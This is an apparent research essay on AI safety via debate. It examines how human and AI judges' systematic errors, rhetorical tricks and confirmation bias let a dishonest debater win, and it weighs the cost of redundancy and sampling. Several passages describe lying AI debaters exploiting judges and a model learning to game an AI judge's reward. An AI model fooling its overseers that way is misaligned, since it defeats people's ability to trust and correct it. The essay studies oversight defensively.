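Cross-examination can hold Alice to one meaning of "between 5 and 10", but the judge still has to work out which numbers are prime. Most leaves are harder to judge than that, and a wrong verdict at one of them can decide the whole debate, however well the debaters argue.

Asking several readers the same question removes some of the judge's errors. Suppose the judge must say whether study 12 assigned students at random, and one reader in five gets this wrong through haste. If eleven readers answer separately and the majority decides, the verdict is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. But if 60% of readers get it wrong because they believe a trial is randomised whenever its two groups are the same size, a majority of eleven is wrong about 75% of the time, so asking more people makes the verdict worse.

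The second error is systematic, so avoiding it requires a different question, such as who decided which students got caffeine. A reader can answer that from the methods section without knowing what makes a trial random. A different leaf question usually needs a different subclaim above it, so systematic errors call for a second decomposition, while repeating the question is enough for random ones.

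### Errors in unknown places

UK AISI's safety case sketch and Anthropic's research agenda both treat systematic human error as a weak point of debate. Irving (2025) proposes a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He treats the full debate tree as a long computation that consults a human at its leaves. Theorists had typically assumed that this computation would give a safe answer despite human errors if anyone could run it in full. Irving thinks it more realistic to assume that the computation would be safe if the human made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, but is unsafe with real people.

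He then assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, measured over some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. (This ε counts questions, while the ε in the definition of stability is an error rate for each subclaim.) If people do know which questions the judge gets wrong, he hopes they can deal with the errors by other means.

A new rule in the debate lets Bob choose a classifier that marks questions making up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever a marked question reaches the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any such set of questions.

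The rule protects against false claims because the judge's real errors are one of the sets that Bob may mark. If Alice's case depends on the judge getting some leaves wrong, an honest Bob marks those leaves and corrects them. Her claim then fails, as it would with a judge who made no errors.

A dishonest Bob can use the same power against a true claim. He can spoil a fraction ε of the answers on top of those the judge already gets wrong. To be sure of winning, Alice needs an argument that survives errors on up to a fraction 2ε of the questions.

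### One leg and three legs

Suppose there are 1,000 possible leaf questions, all equally likely under μ, and ε is 0.2%. The judge is then wrong on at most two questions, and Bob may overwrite two answers. Alice truthfully claims that caffeine improves learning, and for now the judge answers every question in her argument correctly.

If Alice offers one argument with ten steps that must all hold, Bob changes the answer about how long study 12 ran, and she loses. If she offers three such arguments, any one of which is enough, and their 30 leaf questions all differ, Bob has to break each argument separately. He can break only two, so the third still supports the claim.

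| Alice's argument | Fewest overwritten answers that defeat it |
|---|---|
| One leg of ten steps | 1 |
| Three legs, any suffices, one leaf question in common | 1 |
| Three legs, majority, no leaf questions in common | 2 |
| Three legs, any suffices, no leaf questions in common | 3 |
| Majority of 99 papers with 66 in favour, one question per paper | 17 |

In the second row, all three legs might depend on the question of whether exam scores measure learning, and Bob then needs to change only that answer. Alice gains nothing by repeating a question, because Bob marks the question itself and can overwrite the answer every time she asks.

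If the judge's two errors fall in two of Alice's legs, she loses those legs before Bob starts. He can then break two more, so she needs five legs to be safe.

Now suppose the claim is false. Each of the three legs contains a false step, and the judge wrongly accepts the false steps in the first two. Under the ordinary rules, Alice needs only one leg, so she defends the first and wins. Under Irving's rule, Bob corrects both answers, the judge rejects the third leg unaided, and Alice loses. Bob could not have corrected all three answers if the judge had also accepted the false step in the third leg, but the assumption rules out a third error among the 1,000 questions.

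### Which questions the fraction counts

Irving calls this protocol "misleading as stated" because it leaves μ unspecified. His two candidates are a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, and the distribution that debate itself induces, meaning the leaf questions that trained debaters bring to the judge.

The judge's error rate on the questions people normally ask could be very different from its error rate on the questions that debates end on. Suppose the judge is wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask, and all of its errors are on questions about trials that test the same students twice. A dishonest Alice who has learned this will choose subclaims that lead to such trials, and 60% of debates might end on one.

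If μ is the natural distribution and ε is 1%, Bob may mark all of these questions and correct every mistake. But he may also overwrite the judge's answers on any other set of that size. If trained debaters bring the judge only unusual questions, which together make up less than 1% of the natural distribution, Bob can overwrite the answer at every leaf and Alice can never win.

If μ is the induced distribution, Bob may mark only 1% of the questions that debates reach, even if the judge is wrong on 60% of them. In that case, the assumption behind the rule is false and the protection fails. Researchers can at least observe the induced distribution in the trained debaters' behaviour, whereas they may not know the natural one. With either choice, the limit on the judge's errors remains an assumption.

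### A tiny fraction can cover a whole topic

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai replaced the human with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. Alice claims that a particular program T stops, and μ gives every program equal weight. The questions relevant to T are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob can overwrite the answers to all of them. Alice loses unless she can settle the matter without the oracle.

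Dai was not sure how relevant the analogy was. He asked if he was right to assume that Bob picks his classifier after seeing the question under debate. In the version of the protocol that Irving describes for actual debaters, the question does come first.

The same thing can happen with ordinary questions. If one in 100,000 questions people ask is about caffeine and learning, an ε of 1% lets Bob overwrite all the questions on that topic, and 3,000 legs would help Alice no more than three. She could avoid this if μ covered only questions about caffeine and learning. But the judge would then have to be right on 99% of those, and a single misconception about randomised trials could make it wrong on far more than 1%.

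Dai also asked how anyone would set ε, since experiments cannot measure how often people are wrong on questions whose right answers nobody knows. Irving replied that for some questions, larger teams with more expertise and time can produce better answers. Comparing these with the ordinary judge's answers gives some idea of the error rate, but only if one knows μ, which is hard to determine. Irving suggested that developers could otherwise raise ε until the system stops making progress on the task they care about, then lower it a little.

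Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". It sets ε by how much protection the developers can provide, regardless of how often the judge is wrong. If progress stops at an ε of 1% and the judge errs on 3% of questions, the guarantee would not apply to the debates. His reply did not address the halting oracle.

### A saved copy as the classifier

A classifier has to give a verdict on every possible question, so Bob cannot write it out during a debate. Irving's solution borrows the saved copies of cross-examination:

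1. The debate starts with a question.
2. The protocol saves a copy of Bob, whom Irving calls Cliff.
3. To find out if a leaf question is marked, someone asks Cliff whether he rejects it. The protocol resets Cliff to the saved state each time, so he cannot adapt to earlier questions.
4. The protocol draws sample questions from μ and checks that Cliff does not reject too many.
5. Alice and Bob debate as usual, and Bob may set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

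The sampling in step 4 takes few resources because it involves Cliff and not the judge. If the limit is 1% and Cliff would reject 3% of questions, he will reject about 30 in a sample of 1,000, while the limit allows about 10. Alice and Bob both continue from the point where the protocol saved Cliff, so each should know what he will reject and can plan around it.

Cliff has to decide in advance which of the judge's answers to distrust anywhere in the tree, which is difficult because the tree may be enormous. Irving would prefer to build Cliff up step by step as the debate descends, giving each branch a share of the allowance, but he doesn't know how. Different branches can lead to the same leaf question. For example, the length of study 12 might be relevant both to whether the study meets Alice's criteria and to whether longer trials find larger effects. Bob could then count the question against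 the allowance in one branch, count it twice, or reject the judge's answer in one branch and accept it in the other.

Another problem is that debaters with limited computing power can guard only against sets of errors that have a short description, such as "trials that test the same students twice". But a judge's mistakes need not follow any pattern that Bob can state. Irving expects, though without confidence, that something meaningful would still hold in this case.

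### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the halting problem by instead counting errors over the questions that the computation itself asks. If it asks 1,000 questions and is 1%-robust, changing ten or fewer answers can't alter the result. When all the questions are about one topic, nobody can hide that whole topic within 1% of them. But the judge must answer 99% of these particular questions correctly.

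Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so one mistake can change much of what follows. Under the definition of robustness, only the original mistake counts as an error. Suppose the judge wrongly says that study 12 ran long enough, and therefore receives five more questions about it and answers them correctly. That counts as one error, although the record now differs from the correct one in six places.

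In Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocol for such computations, the checker draws 2/ε answers at random from the list the prover has committed to and asks the judge the corresponding questions. With ε at 1%, this takes 200 questions. If more than 1% of the listed answers disagree with the judge's, the chance that all 200 draws miss them is less than 14%. Allowing for other ways to cheat, the theorem guarantees that the checker rejects a false result at least half the time, and repeating the protocol lowers the chance of accepting one.

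An answer is "false" here if it differs from the judge's. Suppose the judge is wrong on 1% of the questions and an honest prover lists all the right answers. The checker will find a disagreement and reject her about 87% of the time. To pass, she has to list the answers the judge would give, including the mistakes. This does not harm the result, because robustness means that the judge's answers and the right answers lead to the same conclusion as long as they differ on no more than 1% of the questions.

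Li and colleagues relate this condition to stability. Any change that reverses the result of an ε-robust computation must alter more than a fraction ε of the answers. If there are ℓ answers and each gets a weight of 1/(εℓ), the answers altered by any such change have a total weight of at least 1, and all the weights add up to 1/ε. The fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ, is therefore at most 1/ε. The majority vote over 99 papers, with 66 in favour, withstands 16 changed answers, so ε is 16/99 and the bound is 6.2, while the true value of ρ is 3.9.

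A good ρ does not protect a claim against the judge's errors. If Alice says that exactly one of 20 trials found side effects, her claim that at least one did has a ρ of 1, the best possible, because Bob knows where to look. But the claim rests on a single verdict, so a judge who gets that trial wrong gets the claim wrong.

Deeper trees are also less robust to badly placed errors. In a tree where each claim is decided by majority and supported by 66 of its 99 papers or subclaims, 17 wrong verdicts in the worst places (17% of the leaves) reverse a claim one level above the leaves. With two levels, 289 of 9,801 leaves (2.9%) are enough, and with three, 4,913 of 970,299 (0.5%). Random errors are much less dangerous. If the judge were wrong about each leaf 10% of the time, independently, the majority would be wrong about a claim one level above the leaves only about once in 56,000 cases, and hardly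 any error would reach the root.

Chen and colleagues suggest improving robustness by rephrasing questions or asking several people, but they leave open how to turn that intuition into a theorem. They also list identifying which realistic tasks are robust as future work. The answer depends partly on whether people's mistakes are closer to random or worst-case errors.

### How human judges go wrong

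Two recent sets of experiments suggest that many of the judge's mistakes are not random. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side spoke three times, setting out the facts, then arguing, then rebutting.

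Each story had one plain debate and 16 in which one side used a rhetorical trick in its arguments and rebuttals, for a total of 68 debates. The four tricks were leaning on a first impression, padding the argument, using jargon, and committing logical fallacies. The honest side used each trick in some debates and the dishonest side used it in others, which separated the effect of the trick from the effect of being right.

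They recruited 400 people online and excluded 31 who failed a check on the story or read too fast. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate, with a small bonus for naming the culprit. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

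A shift of this size does more damage when many judges vote. Suppose 55% of judges would side with the truth in a plain debate. A majority vote of 101 judges is then right about 84% of the time. If a trick lowers the 55% by 8.6 points, the majority is right only about 23% of the time.

When asked afterwards, only 30% of judges correctly named the side that had used a trick. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, so noticing a trick may help a judge resist it.

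Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so the gap may be at least partly due to one pair of stories being harder than the other.

The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. They also instructed the models to use the tricks, so the experiment does not show whether training would teach debaters to use them. The judges read whole debates about guilt, whereas a judge at the leaf of a tree answers a much narrower question.

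*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) studied people who know an AI system's answer before they check it. In the first study, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model that was right on three of the four. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

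Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both options. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis those participants did better on the questions the model got wrong. Across both groups, participants reached the right answer in 72 conversations where the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the person had caught the model in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both.

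In the second study, 106 people each worked through 48 such questions over several weeks. They saw a model's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. One group also got a list of research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer. The group with the list was right 73% of the time, and the group without it was right 74% of the time.

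People in both groups were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a second wave of participants, who received $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, suggesting that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. But ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer were right 73% of the time, so some of the wrong answers may also have looked right in the sources. In the conference version, Recchia and colleagues add that their null results apply only to the simple protocols they tested and are little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

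### Several questions to one judge

When a judge rules on several of Alice's legs in turn, one verdict may influence the next. Suppose Alice's claim is false, the rules require two legs to hold, and the judge accepts a false leaf 10% of the time. If the verdicts are independent, Alice wins 1% of the time. If accepting the first leg makes the judge expect the second to hold too, and so accept its false leaf 30% of the time, Alice wins 3% of the time. The second verdict would still raise the judge's confidence, even though it is weaker evidence than an independent verdict.

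The rules could require a different person to judge each leaf, without seeing the main claim or the other verdicts. This would prevent beliefs from building up during a debate, but a leaf question can still reveal what the AI system is arguing for. For example, Recchia and colleagues worry that a person checking whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it says it is safe can guess the model's answer before the debate begins.

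Separate judges also share biases. Each person in the detective study judged one debate and didn't know the others' verdicts, yet the tricks shifted verdicts in the same direction overall. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, argued that debate needs a much richer theory of human error. He wrote that tiredness and haste produce mostly random mistakes, while manipulation can produce mistakes in a predictable direction. Adding judges would help only with the random mistakes.

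Some systematic errors are easy to correct once someone has identified them. If speaking first is an advantage, half the judges can hear Alice first and the other half can hear Bob first. A length limit can limit padding. Irving's rule is meant for errors that nobody has identified, and the choice of leaf questions matters most for those errors.

Among the 242 judges in the detective study who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues did not test whether directing judges to such evidence would make them more accurate, and the physical evidence may have been clearer in the easier stories. If the pattern held elsewhere, Alice would do better to build her second leg from things a judge can look up, such as dates, counts and published tables, than from more questions about whether a study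 was well designed.

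## What redundancy costs in judge time, debate length and computation

A second leg made of dates and published tables may be easy to judge, but Alice still has to write it and the debaters have to argue about it. This requires verdicts from the judge, rounds of debate, computation by the debaters, and sometimes repeated debates. A method that saves one of these can use more of another.

This example uses the tree with three levels and 99 subclaims under every claim, which has 970,299 leaves. In each round, Alice breaks down one claim and answers all 99 subclaims. The sampling rows below use Li and colleagues' protocol, in which Bob draws subclaims at random with weights that depend on the combining rule. In these rows, the debate repeats until the chance of catching a liar reaches 95%.

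| Method | Debates | Rounds in all | Leaf verdicts | Subclaims Alice answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path | 1 | 3 | 1 | 297 |
| Every leaf | 1 | 9,901 | 970,299 | 980,199 |
| Three legs at the root only, all followed | 1 | 9 | 3 | 891 |
| Three legs at every level, all followed | 1 | 39 | 27 | 3,861 |
| Sampling, ρ = 4 | 190 | 570 | 190 | up to 25,443 |
| Sampling, ρ = 1.98 | 22 | 66 | 22 | up to 4,455 |
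| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 980,199 |

With k legs at the root, a debate takes k times the work of one path. With k legs under every claim, a tree with d levels needs k^d leaf verdicts, so five legs at each of three levels would need 125. If a verdict takes five minutes, judging all of the roughly one million leaves in the full tree would take about 40 years of full-time work. Judging the 190 sampled debates would take 16 hours, and judging the 22 would take less than two hours.

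The methods in these rows protect against different problems. Following several legs helps an honest Alice whose first leg contains a mistake, but it assumes that Bob can find the flaws in a liar's legs. Sampling catches a liar even when Bob doesn't know where the flaw is, but it doesn't help an honest Alice who makes mistakes.

The two sampling rows differ only in how much evidence agrees with Alice. A ρ of 4 means that roughly 66 of the 99 papers at each level agree with her, and a ρ of 1.98 means that all 99 do. She answers 99 subclaims per round in both cases, but the second case needs about a ninth as much judge time. Spare evidence inside a decomposition therefore reduces the work of checking it, while extra legs add work. However, Alice cannot choose how many papers agree with her.

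### How many debates it takes to catch a lie

A liar loses each sampled debate with probability at least ρ^−d, which is 1 in 64 when ρ is 4 and the debate has three levels. Her chance of surviving n debates is then at most (1 − 1/64)^n, so a judge needs about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of catching her and about 290 for 99%. If ρ is 1.98, she loses each debate with probability at least about 1 in 8, and 22 debates are enough for 95%.

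Reaching 95% takes roughly 3ρ^d debates. When ρ is 4, adding a fourth level therefore adds only one round to each debate but raises the number of debates from 190 to about 765. If all 99 subclaims had to hold at every level, ρ^d would equal the number of leaves, and repeated sampling would take about three times as much work as reading the whole tree.

Li and colleagues let the number of debates grow as ρ^d log n, where n is the length of the question, so that the chance of missing a lie shrinks as questions get longer. They describe this as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and the computation needed to verify them. The debates can run in parallel, so 190 of them can take no longer than one, apart from the time the judge spends on the verdicts.

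### Room for honest slips

Li and colleagues' guarantee for an honest Alice does not cover mistakes she makes, but their bound gives a rough idea of how many she can make before she appears to be lying.

Let e be the probability that Alice has answered a subclaim wrongly when the debate reaches it. A debate visits d subclaims, so she has slipped on at least one of them with probability at most d × e. Treat every such slip as a loss. The judge can then tell her from a liar, by counting losses over many debates, only if

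d × e < ρ^−d.

With three levels, e must be below about 0.5% when ρ is 4, and below about 4% when ρ is 1.98.

This calculation assumes that Alice's opening answer is right, that her slips do not change the combining rule's result or push ρ over the limit, and that e is the same at every level. It also assumes that a computer makes the random draws, because a dishonest Bob who knew about a slip would steer towards it. Finally, it assumes that the liar has hidden her lies as well as possible; a clumsier liar would lose more often and be easier to distinguish.

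Near these limits, telling an honest Alice from a lying one would take an enormous number of debates. Even well inside them, the judge cannot reject a claim after a single loss. With a ρ of 4 and an e of 0.1%, an honest Alice loses about 0.3% of debates, so over 190 debates she has a 43% chance of losing at least one. To keep that chance below 5%, she could make a mistake on at most about 1 subclaim in 11,000. A better rule is to run about 600 debates and reject the claim if she loses five or more. The chance that an honest Alice fails and the chance that a liar passes are then both below 5%.

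Random errors by the judge raise the number further. If the judge is wrong about a fraction j of leaves, in either direction, both an honest Alice and a liar lose some debates they should have won, and the gap between their loss rates shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2j. The table gives the approximate number of debates needed to keep both kinds of mistake to about 5%, with an e of 0.1%:

| Share of leaves the judge gets wrong | ρ = 4 | ρ = 1.98 |
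|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 35 |
| 5% | 4,600 | 80 |
| 16% | 20,000 | 240 |

The 16% is the error rate of human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023). Skilled human debaters argued over questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read, and the judges picked the right answer in 84% of the 154 debates. They were judging whole debates, and a judge at a single leaf should do better, though nobody has measured by how much.

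The same experiment gives a rough idea of how often honest debaters make mistakes. In 8% of the mistaken verdicts, the honest debater had said something false and been caught, which comes to about two of the 154 debates, or 1.3%. That is close to the 1.6% of debates that a careful liar loses at a ρ of 4, but far below the 13% she loses at a ρ of 1.98. These were free-text debates with no tree, so the comparison is only suggestive. Michael and colleagues also dropped Irving and colleagues' rule that any exposed lie loses the debate, because even strong human debaters make mistakes, such as misreading the story.

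### Writing the whole argument out

In *doubly-efficient debate*, one debater writes out the complete argument and the other points to one wrong step, which saves the judge almost all the work. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the judge answers a constant number of questions however long the argument is, provided that human verdicts are deterministic. Li and colleagues consider the debaters' work infeasible in most cases.

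In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the work required by recursive and doubly-efficient debate, using the example of an AI system that submits a large change to software. In a recursive debate, Bob might claim that one function returns the wrong value. Alice traces through the function, Bob disputes a call to a library, Alice quotes the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice would have to document every part of the code in advance, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection.

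*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al.) counts the bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. It represents the argument as a circuit of simple logical steps, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob gives the address of a wrong one. The judge reads the address and three more bits, for the step's result and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million steps, that is only 23 bits.

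The same paper also describes a protocol in which the debaters walk through the circuit from the top, taking turns to choose which input to follow. The judge reads every move, so the amount of reading grows with the circuit's depth. For a circuit with a million steps and a depth of 1,000, the judge would read about 1,000 bits instead of 23, but the debaters would exchange only 1,000 moves instead of a million. No protocol can get far below 23 bits, because a judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input.

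In this model, redundancy adds almost nothing to the judge's work. Three legs triple the size of the circuit, which adds about two bits to the address, while Alice and Bob do three times as much work. A human judge reads sentences rather than bits, but redundancy should also add little work for a person whom Bob directs to one paragraph in a very long document.

Doubly-efficient debate tolerates errors much less well, though, because Bob may point to any wrong step, including a harmless one. If Alice answers 980,199 subclaims and gets each wrong 0.1% of the time, she can expect nearly 1,000 errors. Answering each subclaim three times independently and taking the majority still leaves about three expected errors. With five independent answers per subclaim, the chance that any error remains falls to about 1%, but she has to produce 4.9 million answers.

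Which method is cheaper depends on the price of the judge's time. Suppose an answer costs a tenth of a cent and a verdict takes five minutes. With an e of 0.1%, a perfect judge and a ρ of 4, sampling takes about 600 debates. Alice gives at most 66,000 different answers, which cost at most $66, and the judge works for 50 hours. Doubly-efficient debate costs about $4,900 in computation and takes five minutes of judging, so it is cheaper if the judge's time costs more than about $97 an hour. This comparison assumes that all answers cost the same. If Alice can only answer a subclaim near the root by working through everything below it, sampling saves no computation.

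Doubly-efficient debate needs far more human judgments when judges disagree with each other. In the caffeine example, Alice might say that 75% of raters would find a serious flaw in a study. If Bob objects, the judge has to ask many raters to check the figure. A hundred raters would estimate it with a standard error of about four percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 75% from 60% but not from 72%.

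How precise the estimate has to be depends on a number K, defined so that if none of the raters' probabilities changes by more than δ, the chance of a final "yes" changes by at most Kδ. The number of human judgments grows as K². An argument that holds only if 99 near-certain verdicts all hold has a K of about 99, so it needs nearly 10,000 times as many judgments as one with a K of 1.

The constants in the proof are also large. The published protocol has the judge draw 192 × (150K)² × log 100 samples, which is about 20 million when K is 1. An honest Alice is then guaranteed to win only 60% of debates and a liar may win 40%, so the judge would have to take the majority result of about 65 debates to be right 95% of the time. A real system may need far fewer samples and debates than the proof requires. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

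Chen and colleagues' spot checks, which require the prover to commit to every answer at the start, fall between the two. If 66 of 99 subclaims support each claim, a liar has to falsify at least 0.5% of the leaves. A checker who samples leaves uniformly therefore needs about 590 verdicts to find a false one 95% of the time, while Bob's sampling needs about 174.

### What the judge has to read

Once someone has found a contradiction between two statements, the judge can check it quickly by reading the two quotes and deciding whether both can be true. Bob has to find the pair, which can take a lot of computation because 99 siblings form 4,851 pairs and the 970,299 leaves form about 470 billion. Contradictions that involve more statements take the judge longer to check, and in Barnes and Christiano's formal logic example, one can involve all 128 leaves.

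Independence is harder to show because it means that the two legs share no premise. Bob can expose a shared premise with two quotations, but to show that there is none, Alice would have to compare every subclaim in one leg with every subclaim in the other, which makes 9,801 pairs if each leg has 99. In practice, the judge has to take Bob's failure to name a shared premise as evidence of independence, and that evidence is only as reliable as Bob is at finding and naming one.

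A judge must also check the combining rule. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify it, and they allow a correct decomposition to be rejected if it is hard to verify. A debater who offers a rejected decomposition loses at once. For the 99 papers, somebody has to agree that a majority of them would settle the question and that the list leaves out nothing important. A simple program could check the arithmetic but not these points.

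In 190 sampled debates, Alice presents at most 257 different decompositions: one at the root, up to 66 below it and up to 190 at the next level. If a person has to approve each one, the approvals can outnumber the leaf verdicts. A wrong approval at the root affects all 190 debates, whereas a wrong leaf verdict affects only one.

The debate rules could instead treat the rule's validity as another subclaim that must hold, which Bob can challenge like any other, much as in Barnes and Christiano's question about which answer looks better overall. For a majority with 66 papers in favour, this raises ρ from 3.9 to 4.9. With three levels, the number of debates needed for 95% then rises from about 174 to about 347. The judge reviews fewer decompositions, but each debate is less likely to catch a lie.

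### What real judges and training runs cost

Michael and colleagues measured how much judges had to read in their human debates. The average debate lasted 2.7 rounds, and the debaters revealed 3.5% of the story. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer that is wrong half of the time. Consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds on average and revealed 5.8% of the story, yet judges were right only 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants needed more quotations because judges had no other reason to believe them, whereas a debater's claim gains some credibility without evidence if the opponent fails to refute it.

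Sessions averaged about 1,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading one takes four minutes, and reading 190 would take nearly 13 hours. Judges also lost 0.05 points from their scores for each extra round. In consultancy, a round gave them about 0.01 bits of information on average, too little to justify the penalty, compared with 0.09 bits in human debate.

Some errors came from ending debates early to save time. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could answer the judge's final reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both cases. In 38% of the mistakes, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater that a second reader might have noticed. These percentages come from only about 24 mistakes, and one mistake could have several causes.

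People are too slow to judge most training debates. If a short debate between AI models costs half a cent, 100,000 of them cost $500, but a person who spent five minutes judging each one would need about four years of full-time work. Researchers therefore mostly train with AI judges, and the main limit becomes the judge's weaknesses instead of the time people have for judging.

The gains from debate so far are modest. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judge accuracy rose by four percentage points after debate training that used no signal from known answers. Training consultants to be more persuasive brought no such gain. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that on code, logic and mathematics, debate improved on consultancy only when the judge, a weaker model, was above a certain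 level of ability.

The calculation about judge errors helps explain such a threshold. If the judge is wrong half the time, the gap between honest and dishonest debaters falls to zero, and no number of debates can restore it. Improving the judge may then help more than any amount of repetition. Random errors are also less harmful than errors a model can learn to exploit. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a single model trained directly on an AI judge's reward learned to exploit the judge, although debate training reduced the problem.

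### Where to spend it

Adding readers takes the least extra work at the leaves, because it adds no rounds and Alice has nothing more to write. Suppose a judge misjudges 5% of leaves at random, ρ is 4 and e is 0.1%. Having two people read each leaf, and a third only when they disagree, reduces the error rate to 0.7% and the number of debates from about 4,600 to about 1,100. Each leaf then takes 2.1 verdicts on average, so the total number of verdicts halves, from about 4,600 to about 2,300.

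Even more people should check the root's combining rule, because it is approved only once and every debate depends on that approval. Eleven people could check it in less total judge time than a dozen leaf verdicts take.

Alice should concentrate her own checking on the steps she is unsure of. In the earlier ten-step argument, with nine trivial steps and one that goes wrong 20% of the time, checking every step three times left a failure rate of 10.4%. If she knew which step was hard, she could check the other nine once and use the remaining 21 checks on that one, cutting the failure rate to about 0.1%. If she didn't know, she could use the voting rule from the Towers of Hanoi experiment, which samples each step until one answer leads by three votes and so gives more checks to steps where the answers disagree. It would use about 32 checks, with around five on the hard step, and fail 1.5% of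 the time. These figures assume that repeated checks of the hard step err independently.

A whole second leg is worthwhile mainly when Alice doubts the decomposition itself, since checking can't repair a missing subclaim. She should put it only as high in the tree as the doubt requires. Putting three legs under every claim takes 27 verdicts if the debate follows them all, compared with three if only the root has three legs, and most claims in the tree will have decompositions that nobody seriously disputes.

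In training, one debate per question may be enough, because lying only has to lose more often on average and the judge does not have to identify each lie. With a ρ of 4, Alice would lose about eight of 500 debates if she always lied, and one or two if she were honest and had an e of 0.1%. That difference is a weak training signal. With a ρ of 1.98, she would lose about 64 if she always lied. Trainers would gain more from using questions whose evidence has a wide margin than from repeating debates on questions whose evidence has none.

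Deployment is different because people act on individual answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proposes keeping the debate but removing the human, so that users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Developers could audit a random 1% of answers with the full 600 debates each, which averages six debates per answer. These audits would show how often Alice lies, but any given false answer would have only about a 1% chance of being audited. If a decision is irreversible, the 600 debates have to happen before anyone acts on the answer.
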